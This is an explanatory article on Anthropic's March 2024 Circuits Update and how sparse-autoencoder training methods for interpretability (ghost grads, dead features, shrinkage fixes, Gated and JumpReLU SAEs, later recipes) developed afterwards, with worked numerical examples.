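# Anthropic's March 2024 Circuits Update and what became of its dictionary-learning experiments

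## What the March 2024 note was and the methods it assumes

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers look for meaningful components inside a trained neural network, work out what each one responds to, and trace how several of them combine into a circuit, a part of the network that carries out an identifiable computation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has a team for this work that publishes on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. On 21 March 2024 the team posted a short collection of notes there, the March issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

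The March 2024 note came out between two long papers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., October 2023) extracted readable concepts from a language model with a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already in commercial use. In March the team was still working towards models of that size and had just changed its mind about how to train its dictionary-learning models.

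### The Circuits Updates

The team started the series in May 2023 to share work in progress that it expected to publish properly later, and findings too small for a paper. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), it asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's short, informal talk at a lab meeting rather than "a mature paper". The June 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still opens with the same request. A claim in an update records what a few researchers believed that month, and some of those beliefs soon changed. Three items in the January and February 2024 issues now carry notices saying so and referring readers to the March issue.

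The March issue has three parts. Joshua Batson, Brian Chen and Andy Jones wrote the first, which uses learned features to find a circuit quickly and tests this on a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport. In the second, Adly Templeton, Tom Conerly, Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan withdrew several training changes the team had recommended earlier, because bug fixes and newer changes had made them redundant. Batson, Nicholas L. Turner, Chen and Adam Pearce wrote the third and longest part, a commentary on research by other groups.

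That commentary covers a study of a model that plays the board game Othello, a mathematical account of how a network could compute with more concepts than it has dimensions, and two fixes to attribution patching, a fast approximate way of finding which components matter for an output. It also covers work by Rushing and Nanda on self-repair. When researchers remove a piece of a network to study it, later parts often make up for the loss, so the piece looks less important than it was. Rushing and Nanda traced about 30% of the effect, on the tokens where it matters most, to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard size. (A token is a word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit.) LayerNorm can cause self-repair even if no part of the model learned to compensate, because removing one contribution shortens the vector and the rescaling then magnifies what is left,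 including contributions from other components that favour the same answer.

### Why single neurons mislead

The obvious component to study is the neuron, a single number in one of the network's layers, but most neurons in a language model have no single meaning. Bricken and colleagues found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

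The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. On this view, each concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the network uses more directions than the space has dimensions. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature looks like slightly activating others, which is called interference. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two despite the interference.

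Five features can share two dimensions as long as they are rarely active together. Suppose their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of about 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these false readings, but also weakens the true one. If the two features on either side of a third are both active, the third reads 0.62, so a false reading remains even after the subtraction.

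The Anthropic team tried to train a model without superposition, and Bricken and colleagues explain why it gave up. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty but must choose among three equally likely tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always chooses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron is ambiguous, so ordinary language-model training favors polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

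### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative is to leave the model alone and decompose its activations afterwards. Dictionary learning does this by describing each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple two-layer network that performs the task, and its learned directions are what the team calls features. Write x for the activation vector. The first layer, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is active:

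f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = Df + c

The columns of D are the feature directions, which the 2023 recipe held at length 1. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the data:

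loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the total feature activation multiplied by λ.

Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4), the offsets are zero, λ = 1, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild the vector together with activations 3 and 4, for a loss of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with activation 5, for a loss of 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the one with fewer active features.

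The encoder's task is harder because it must find that answer in a single step. If it only measured how far the vector points along each dictionary direction, it would get 3, 4 and 5 and activate all three features, and the decoder would then rebuild (6, 8), twice the input. This is one reason Bricken and colleagues let the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's. In their trained SAEs, features with similar decoder directions had encoder vectors that tilted away from each other, which reduced this crosstalk.

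"Towards Monosemanticity" applied dictionary learning to a layer of 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors and learning dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The neuron most closely correlated with this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed the feature.

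Some dictionary-learning algorithms are more powerful than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team preferred SAEs partly because they can handle very large datasets, and partly because it worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Anthropic had already reported in May 2023 that SAEs were more fragile than the classic methods and more sensitive to their training settings, so much of the team's effort went into training techniques.

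### Three quantities to watch

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Researchers want to keep it low, but a count changes in whole steps and gives training no gradient to follow, so they use the L1 penalty as a substitute. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, out of as many as 34 million. By contrast, the Othello study's SAEs averaged roughly 60 to 100 active features for vectors of only 128 numbers, and Anthropic commented that features in such dictionaries tend to be polysemantic when they fire weakly. Those SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but this is not much of an achievement with so many active features.

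A dead feature is one that has stopped activating. The cut-off is a convention, which the team set at 2 million tokens without activity in January 2024 and at 10 million by May. Because ReLU is flat below zero, a feature that never fires gets no gradient from the loss that could revive it, yet it still uses computation. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Templeton, Batson and Henighan blamed the L1 penalty for killing features before they reach a useful direction, and described this as a constant struggle.

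The same penalty causes shrinkage. In the example above, an activation of 5 rebuilds the vector perfectly, but 4.5 gives a lower loss because the error term rises by 0.25 while the penalty falls by 0.5. A feature acting alone loses λ/2 whatever its size, so weak activations lose the largest share of their value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the case of a feature whose activation should be 1 but comes out as ½. An activation that should be 0.4 would come out as 0.

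In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024), Wright and Sharkey call shrinkage "feature suppression" and treat it as a cause of the gap between SAE reconstructions and the real activations. They cite a small model, Pythia-70m, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40 when an SAE's output replaced the activations at one layer. The two figures alone don't show how much of that rise is due to shrinkage.

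### Numbers and looking

None of these quantities measures whether a feature is meaningful. In May 2023 the team hoped to use a single score based on the amount of information needed to write down a dictionary and its activations. On synthetic data, the score identified the right number of features. On real activations, it failed to track interpretability, so Bricken and colleagues instead used a mixture of reconstruction error, counts of how often features fire, toy models with known answers, and reading examples by hand.

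On 8 March 2024, about two weeks before the March issue, team members Olah and Jermyn published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that defends the last of these. They argue that interpretability is too young a science to lean on summary statistics, because nobody yet knows which statistics track the things that matter, and measuring them carefully does not settle that. They want qualitative results to count as evidence in their own right. Their proposed test is the "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to have come from chance or the instrument, as with the first cells seen under a microscope. They concede that it is very easy to fool oneself this way. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on give beautifully structured pictures, but most of the structure comes from the image.

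The team takes its cautionary example from its own work. To fix shrinkage, Jermyn and others had tried a tanh-based penalty, which levels off for strong activations. Anthropic reported in February that this penalty beat the L1 penalty, often by a wide margin, on both L0 and the share of the model's performance preserved after reconstruction. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret, with some firing on more than a tenth of all tokens.

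It is a little odd, then, that the March withdrawals relied on training loss, which is also a summary statistic. In the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team wrote that its work on training had aimed to lower the loss and had not addressed the fact that loss is not the ultimate objective.

### From one layer to a production model

Scale was the reason for the hurry. Bricken and colleagues had estimated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model under study. Nobody knew whether the method would still work at that size, or whether anyone could afford to test it. The site's feed, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, gives the dates of what followed.

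- 4 October 2023: *Towards Monosemanticity* appears, with results from a one-layer model and advice for others who want to train SAEs.
- 23 January 2024: in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team reports interpretable features in an eight-layer model and preliminary ones in models with billions of parameters, many of which respond to the same concept in several languages. Very large SAEs can easily have more than half their features dead, and the team recommends a remedy, ghost grads.
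- 23 February 2024: the team adds that ghost grads help a great deal on one-layer models and, in first experiments, make little difference on larger ones.
- 21 March 2024: the March issue withdraws ghost grads and other changes, and promises the replacements for later.
- 26 April 2024: the team, now 17 people, publishes its new training recipe, which has handled SAEs with millions of features, and a study of how best to divide computing power between more features and longer training.
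- 21 May 2024: *Scaling Monosemanticity* appears. Its three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, account for at least 65% of the variance in the activations at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, though most of the features in the largest one are dead.

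## The training changes that the note withdrew

In the March note, Anthropic's team withdrew its old advice in only a few sentences, without calling it mistaken. The techniques had improved the training process of the time, but other changes had since superseded them.

In the notices it added to the January and February issues, the team named three of these techniques: ghost grads, a method for reviving dead features; beta1, a setting that controls how much each training step depends on earlier steps; and pruning, which deletes features that contribute little.

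### Why features die

Dead features stay dead because a feature that never fires gets no gradient, but this doesn't explain how they die in the first place. Anthropic's February account of this started from the observation that most features in very wide SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found the same thing when replicating the 2023 work in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. More than half of the features in his replication were of this kind, each firing on fewer than one token in 10,000. They weren't strictly dead, since a feature just under that rate still fires almost 200 times in 2 million tokens. Their encoder vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, and training with a different random seed produced that direction again. Their decoder vectors looked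 random.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan traced the shared direction to a small number of neurons in the language model that are weakly active on almost all text. The rare features put almost all their weight on these neurons, whereas ordinary features put weight on both these and other neurons.

The proposed explanation starts with a feature whose decoder direction is useless. Whenever the feature fires, it makes the loss worse, so the gradient lowers its activation and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The weakly active neurons are an exception because the 2023 encoder subtracts an offset, c, from its input. After the subtraction, each of these neurons supplies nearly the same nonzero number on every token. If that number is −0.2, a weight of 1.5 on it lowers the feature's input by 0.3 on every token, just as a lower bias would. So the updates that weaken the activation lower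 the bias and increase these weights. All the failing features drift in the same direction because they receive the same constant inputs.

The team offered this as a possible explanation and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. If it is right, the strange cluster is another effect of the L1 penalty.

### Resampling and ghost grads

Bricken and colleagues had dealt with the problem by resampling. At intervals during training, they identified the features that had stopped firing and gave them new encoder and decoder weights, chosen to fit inputs that the live features reconstructed badly.

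Ghost grads, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced in January 2024, works at every training step instead. It adds a term to the loss that gives dead features a gradient:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, r = x − x̂, which is the part of the input it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again with only the dead features, using the exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Multiply the combined output of the dead features by whatever factor makes it half as long as r.
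4. Compute the squared error between r and this scaled output.
5. Multiply that error by whatever factor makes it equal to the ordinary reconstruction error, and add the result to the loss.

The gradient calculation treats both factors as constants.

The exponential lets a training signal reach dead features. Suppose the input to a dead feature's activation function is −3. ReLU returns 0 and has a slope of 0, so training can't change the feature. The exponential returns about 0.05 and has a slope of about 0.05, which is small but enough to learn from. Its output is also always positive, so the only way to increase it is to raise the input towards zero, above which ReLU would switch the feature back on.

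The half-length rule in step 3 determines which features get that encouragement. With a residual of length 1 and a single dead feature, the squared error is 0.25 if the feature's scaled output points the same way as the residual and 1.25 if it points at a right angle. The gradient therefore turns the decoder direction towards the residual. A stronger output lowers the error only if the direction is within 60 degrees of the residual, and raises it beyond that angle, so the feature becomes active again once its direction is close enough.

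The procedure is easy to get wrong. *A note on ghost grads*, a short online explainer, warns against adding the decoder's offset c to the dead features' output in step 2, a mistake its author had seen in more than one implementation. The ordinary reconstruction x̂ already contains c, so the dead features' output should match the residual without it.

Anthropic reported that SAEs trained with ghost grads had very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the computation, but this was often worthwhile because more than half of the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. Training an SAE with 100,000 features and ghost grads takes about as much computation as training a resampled one with 200,000. If over half of the resampled SAE's features die, the smaller SAE ends up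 with more live features.

### A bug that helped

In February, Tom Conerly reported a bug in the team's implementation of ghost grads. For an initial stretch of training, the code had marked every feature as dead, so every feature received the ghost term. Fixing the bug made the results worse, with a higher training loss when the ghost term was excluded. The team said it did not understand well why or when ghost grads helped, and it suspected that better versions existed.

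Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (April 2024) offered a likely explanation for the bug. Senthooran Rajamanoharan trained SAEs on models ranging from a one-layer model to Pythia-2.8B. Ghost grads kept features alive and worked better than training with no remedy. But they typically did worse than resampling, with reconstructions that preserved less of the language model's performance at the same L0.

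Rajamanoharan then worked out the gradient of the ghost term and noticed that the push on each dead feature varies inversely with the number of dead features, which is undesirable. This happens because step 3 scales the combined output to half the residual's length, however many features contribute to it.

If, as a simplification, the dead features in a 10,000-feature SAE share a total push of G, each gets G/10,000 when all the features are dead, G/1,000 when 10% are dead, and all of G when it is the only dead one. There is no obvious reason why reviving a feature should take a stronger push when fewer others are dead. Rajamanoharan fixed this by multiplying the ghost term by the fraction of features that are dead, so that each dead feature gets G/10,000 in all three cases. With this correction, ghost grads consistently beat the original version and did about as well as resampling.

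The bug seems to have accidentally compensated for a flaw in the method. If the code marks all 10,000 features as dead when only 1,000 really are, each of those 1,000 gets G/10,000 instead of G/1,000. The correction would also have given each of them G/10,000. Rajamanoharan only conjectured this explanation, but Google DeepMind's experiments support it. With the original ghost term, results kept improving as the period of treating all features as dead grew from 0 to 100,000 steps. With the corrected term, the length of that period made little difference.

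Dropping the scaling in step 5 of the method changed little. The method lengthened training by at most about 25% in practice, whereas Anthropic had estimated that it would double the training time. Training occasionally became unstable because a feature marked as dead would fire strongly, and the exponential of a large input is huge (about 22,000 for an input of 10). Capping the exponential at 1 for positive inputs solved this.

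DeepMind saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling, since the corrected version of ghost grads only matched it and neither method was better in every case. Resampling did comparatively better on neuron activations, while ghost grads did better on the same layer's output. This surprised the team, because the output is just a linear transformation of the activations, plus a constant.

Other groups kept the basic idea. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) similarly uses dead features to model the residual, for about 10% more computation. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a loss derived from that one and scales it down when few features are dead, which serves the same purpose as Rajamanoharan's correction. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) still used ghost grads itself, on a six-layer model.

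### Beta1, decoder lengths and pruning

Adam, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and uses it to update the weight. The beta1 parameter sets how many batches of data the average covers. At 0.9 it covers roughly the last 10, at 0.99 roughly the last 100, and at 0 only the current one. With a high beta1, a feature's weights keep changing for many batches after it fires, even if it doesn't fire again.

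DeepMind tested a beta1 of 0 while trying to replicate Anthropic's February recommendations. It usually gave better results than 0.99 and never worse, so the team made 0 its default, the only February recommendation it adopted. By then, Anthropic had already announced in March that the choice between 0 and 0.99 no longer mattered in its training setup, and in April it had settled on 0.9. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that a beta1 of 0 had reduced dead features in larger SAEs, but that Anthropic's latest recipe used 0.9. The two findings are compatible because DeepMind had noticed that the effect of beta1 sometimes depended strongly on other settings, and Anthropic had changed many other settings.

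Another February proposal was to let the decoder's feature directions have any length up to 1, whereas the 2023 recipe fixed each length at exactly 1. A longer direction can do the same job with a smaller activation, so the L1 penalty should stretch useful features to full length while leaving useless ones short. DeepMind found that this mostly happened, provided it also pulled all weights slightly towards zero. The features separated into a long group and a short group, and this split roughly matched other measures of usefulness, but the SAEs performed no better or worse.

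DeepMind also tried removing the offset c from the encoder. Results were slightly worse with a beta1 of 0.99 and about the same with a beta1 of 0. Removing the offset changes how training proceeds but not what the encoder can represent, because E(x − c) + b equals Ex + (b − Ec).

As for pruning, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives a detailed example from outside Anthropic. Its authors trained SAEs on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with ghost grads, a beta1 of 0 and decoder lengths of up to 1. They then deleted every feature that met any of these conditions:

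- its decoder length was below 0.99
- its activation never reached 1
- it fired on fewer than one token in a million.

The length test assumes that a useful feature should have grown to full length. The rarest features often had a meaning, but it was usually a specific token in a specific context, which the authors considered too trivial to keep. After pruning, they froze the encoder and retrained the decoder and each feature's scale without the L1 penalty, to undo shrinkage and repair any damage from the deletions. They chose their thresholds by experiment. Anthropic's version of pruning may have worked differently.

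### The April recipe

Anthropic published its replacement for all this on 26 April, five weeks after the March note. The change that the team considered most important was to the sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖

Here Dᵢ is the i-th column of the decoder, which gives the direction of feature i, and ‖Dᵢ‖ is its length. The recipe multiplies each feature's activation by this length and adds the result to the penalty, instead of limiting the length.

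Multiplying each activation by its direction's length keeps training from shrinking the penalty without making anything sparser. In the earlier example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds the vector (3, 4) with an activation of 5. If training could change the length freely and the penalty counted only activations, it could double the direction to (1.2, 1.6) and halve the activation to 2.5, which would give the same reconstruction at half the penalty. A direction 100 times as long would need an activation of only 0.05, so the penalty would almost vanish. Under the April formula, all three versions have the same penalty, because 5 × 1, 2.5 × 2 and 0.05 × 100 are all 5. The 2023 recipe prevented this rescaling by fixing every length at 1, whereas the new one allows it but removes the benefit. After training, the team rescales the directions to length 1 anyway, to simplify its analysis code, and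 adjusts the encoder so that the reconstructions don't change.

The new encoder omits the offset c, so it no longer has the constant inputs that were part of February's account of dying features. The recipe also raises λ gradually from 0 to its full value over the first 5% of training, or 10,000 of the default 200,000 steps. Starting with a lower penalty is a sensible precaution if the full penalty would kill features before they find a useful direction. Other settings make the recipe easier to transfer between models. For example, the team rescales the activations to a standard average length, so that the same λ (5 by default) has the same effect in models of different sizes.

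Under this recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, counting a feature as dead if it had not activated in 10 million samples. The team dropped both resampling and ghost grads, neither of which lowered the loss any further. That makes the recipe unusual, as *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a special loss for dead features, or some equivalent, as part of every major public recipe its authors know of. The team had not tested every April change separately, so it is hard to say which ones made the difference. The low death rate also did not carry over to the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained with the same method a month later.

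The new recipe also scaled better than the 2023 setup, which at large sizes had often produced higher losses, many dead features, or many nearly identical features. The published results for the new recipe come from small models, with 131,072 features in each SAE. Some SAEs were trained on neuron activations and others on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

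| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Model performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, neurons | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| Four-layer model, neurons | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

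The last column measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. A score of 100% would mean no loss of performance.

At the same λ, reconstructing the neurons of the four-layer model uses nearly twice as many active features as in the one-layer model, and the reconstruction is still worse. In the residual-stream rows, raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active features by almost 90% and lowers performance by about 12 percentage points. The last column is less reliable for comparing neurons with the residual stream. This kind of score usually sets zero at the model's performance with the activations deleted, and DeepMind pointed out that deleting the whole residual stream is extremely destructive, so even a mediocre reconstruction can score well.

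Anthropic judged each change mainly by its effect on the loss. It considered a change promising if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the recipe at roughly equal loss. It was wary of relying on L0 because L0 can fluctuate. In some cases, training half as many features for twice as long changed both parts of the loss by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%.

By this standard, a technique that made features easier to interpret without lowering the loss would have looked useless. In a study of training costs in the same issue, the team wrote that an SAE's loss is imperfectly linked to how useful its features are, and that the link might fail at sufficient scale, so researchers still had to look at the features themselves. The team also listed shrinkage among the problems the new recipe had yet to solve, and thought that some retraining after the main run, as Wright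 and Sharkey had proposed, might help.

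## Dead features and shrinkage after the note

In April 2024 Anthropic's team saw no need for a remedy for dead features because fewer than 1% of its features were dying. A month later the same recipe left a much larger share of features dead on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2% of the features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. That left about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live features, so an SAE 32 times larger had only about 11 times as many live features.

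Both reports count a feature as dead if it doesn't activate over 10 million tokens, but they describe different experiments. The results published in April came from small language models and SAEs with 131,072 features. The team said it had also trained SAEs with several million features "without issues", and the Sonnet SAE with 35% dead features falls in that size range. That remark came straight after one saying that the loss kept falling as the team added features, which can happen even when a third of the features are dead.

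The size of the SAE seems to matter more here than the language model. All three Sonnet SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, although their training lengths and learning rates probably differed. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also tried Anthropic's April penalty on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Their SAEs, with about 131,000 features, no longer needed resampling. So the April result also held for another group, on a much larger model, at roughly the SAE size for which Anthropic had published figures.

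Some of the "dead" features may only be rare. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency is above roughly one divided by the number of live features. For the largest SAE, that threshold is about once in 12 million tokens. A feature that fires this rarely has about a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, and would then count as dead. The team still expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

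By the same rule, the SAE might have covered concepts nearly three times rarer if all 34 million features had been alive. In practice, the team found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Sonnet can list every borough.

### The tanh penalty

Shrinkage also remained a problem. Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their SAEs, regardless of how many features they learned or how much computation they used. They mentioned the tanh penalty of February 2024 as a failed attempt to fix it.

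That penalty replaces the cost of an activation f with (A/B) tanh(Bf). A sets how steeply the cost rises near zero, and B sets how soon it levels off. With both equal to 1, and an L1 penalty of the same initial steepness, the costs are:

| Activation | L1 cost | Tanh cost | Slope of L1 cost | Slope of tanh cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.42 |
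| 2 | 2.00 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.07 |

The slope of the penalty causes shrinkage, because it measures how much the penalty falls when the SAE makes an activation slightly smaller. At an activation of 0.1, the L1 and tanh penalties push towards zero almost equally hard, so tanh still discourages a feature from firing weakly. At 2, tanh hardly pushes at all. If a feature acting alone should have an activation of 2, the L1 penalty reduces it to 1.5 and the tanh penalty only to about 1.96.

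Anthropic's team tried to remove the high-frequency features that had made the tanh SAEs hard to interpret. They tested a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the SAE's design, but none worked. One theory was that the L1 penalty works partly because it penalizes strong activations. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a strong enough tanh penalty would also eliminate the high-frequency features, but it did not. The team set the idea aside, though they still expected that a solution to shrinkage might involve a modified penalty.

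### Thresholds

The March note's commentary on other groups' work touched on another possible solution. The works it covered included a long post on computation in superposition, part of which became *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues. They asked whether a network that stores features in superposition could also compute with them without first unpacking them.

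Their main example is a network that must work out, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are true. With 1,000 features, giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons. Instead, each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are true. To check a pair, a later layer averages the neurons that read both of the pair's features. Some of those neurons will occasionally fire because of other features, but if few features are true at once, the average stays close to 0 or 1, so the network needs far fewer neurons.

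The answers in such a network always contain a little interference. Anthropic relayed the paper's suggestion that dictionary learning might therefore benefit from a thresholding activation function, which rounds that interference to zero.

The five features spaced around a circle show the advantage of a threshold over subtraction. When the two features next to a third are active at strength 1, the third gives a false reading of 0.62. An SAE with ReLU can remove it by subtracting 0.62 from every reading, but this also reduces a true reading of 1 to 0.38. A threshold of 0.7 removes the false reading and leaves the true one at 1, but it also removes any feature whose true activation is below 0.7.

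### Gated and JumpReLU SAEs

Google DeepMind's researchers began using thresholds while trying to fix shrinkage. In the Gated SAE paper of April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that an encoder both determines which features are active and estimates how strongly. The L1 penalty helps determine which features are active but distorts the estimates of their strength.

A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature. The first controls the gate, which makes the feature active when the number is above zero, and the second gives the active feature's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's number, so it can shrink that number without shrinking the activation. The two computations share most of their weights, so the SAE needs only two extra parameters per feature. An on-off gate gives training no gradient, so the SAE must also learn to reconstruct the input from the gate's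 numbers, which increases the computation for each training step by up to 50%.

Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction, and they largely eliminated shrinkage. The researchers also tried scaling ordinary SAEs' activations back up after training. Rescaling helped less, probably because the L1 penalty distorts the directions an SAE learns as well as the activation strengths. This is a reason to doubt that any repair after training, like the one Wright and Sharkey proposed, could fully solve the problem.

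With its shared weights, a Gated SAE is mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, an activation function that outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger inputs unchanged. In July, DeepMind's team trained SAEs of that form directly and replaced the L1 penalty with the quantity it stands in for, the number of active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

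When a feature acts alone and its direction has length 1, keeping an activation of size a adds a penalty of λ, and dropping it adds a² to the error. If λ is 0.25, keeping every activation above 0.5 at full strength and dropping the rest minimizes the sum of penalty and error.

Moving a threshold slightly usually doesn't change the count on a single input, so the count still gives no gradient there. But the loss averaged over many inputs changes smoothly, because raising a threshold slightly switches off a small share of activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the gradient of this average loss from the activations within a narrow window around each threshold. The threshold rises if dropping those activations would reduce the penalty more than it would increase the error, and otherwise it falls.

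On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs at the same L0. They matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs, an OpenAI design that keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. JumpReLU SAEs also had few dead features without any resampling or extra loss term. Five people rated 405 features and found no clear difference in interpretability between the three designs.

They did have more features that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs had, and such features tended to be less interpretable. This resembles the problem with tanh. It also somewhat supports the theory that penalizing strong activations keeps features from firing too often, since the Gated SAE's gate still has an L1 penalty. But these features made up fewer than 0.06% of the total, or under 80 in an SAE of that size.

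### The January 2025 recipe

In the January 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's team published a new recipe that used DeepMind's activation function and brought back tanh:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖Dᵢ‖) + P

Here ‖Dᵢ‖ is again the length of feature i's direction, and P is a small penalty on features that do not fire. With directions of length 1, activations of 0.1, 1 and 2 now give sparsity penalties of 0.38, 0.999 and almost exactly 1. The factor of 4 makes this penalty level off early, so its total is close to the number of active features, but it still has a slope that training can use.

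| Part of the recipe | Earlier version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | JumpReLU SAEs, July 2024 | The estimated gradient at the jump trains all the parameters instead of only the thresholds |
| Tanh penalty | February 2024 trial | Combined with a threshold |
| Weighting by decoder length | April 2024 recipe | Moved inside the tanh |
| Gradual rise in λ | First 5% of training in the April 2024 recipe | Continues throughout training |
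| Extra loss for inactive features | Ghost grads | Applies whenever a feature is inactive, without waiting for a long silence |

The penalty P is one of two parts of the recipe that deal with dead features. It pulls inactive features back towards their thresholds, and the team found it extremely helpful. Its coefficient is only 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for the tanh term, because almost every feature is inactive on any given token and the small penalties add up.

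The other part is the starting value of the encoder's bias, which the team set for each feature so that about 10,000 features would fire on every input at the start of training. In an SAE with 1 million features, each one then fires on about 1% of inputs and has many chances to learn a useful direction before λ rises.

The team said it had not extensively tested the individual choices, and it published no results with the recipe, so it is hard to know how much each part contributes or whether the recipe would have prevented the 22 million dead features in the largest Sonnet SAE. The team also didn't explain in the update why a penalty that had made features harder to interpret in 2024 was acceptable a year later.

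Brian Chen and Joshua Batson partly answered this in the April 2025 issue. They wrote that the team had often assumed that features firing on a large share of tokens were noise. They then examined the ten most frequent features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features. They found plausible meanings for six, including features for commas, for newlines and for places where a sentence is unlikely to end. With so many features available, training could have split these ten into rarer ones but didn't, so they suspected that all ten had some interpretable role.

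This weakens the old objection, since a high firing rate no longer counts as a fault in itself. But the update never mentions tanh, four of the ten features remained unexplained, and a cross-layer transcoder solves a different problem from an SAE. Nobody re-examined the 2024 features to check whether they also had meanings the team had missed.

### Whether better training made SAEs more useful

Nearly all of these designs were adopted because they reconstructed better at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this comparison can favor the wrong SAE. They made artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different values of L0. The SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly, while every feature of the SAE with an L0 of 5 was a mixture of true ones. The latter still had a lower squared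 error (2.73) than an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 (4.88).

Mixing features reduces the SAE's reconstruction error because features tend to occur together. Suppose two features at right angles are both active at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one direction. Either feature's true direction leaves an error of 1, but a direction halfway between them can reconstruct the input perfectly. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a minus sign. The paper's example is a French poetry feature that contains a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

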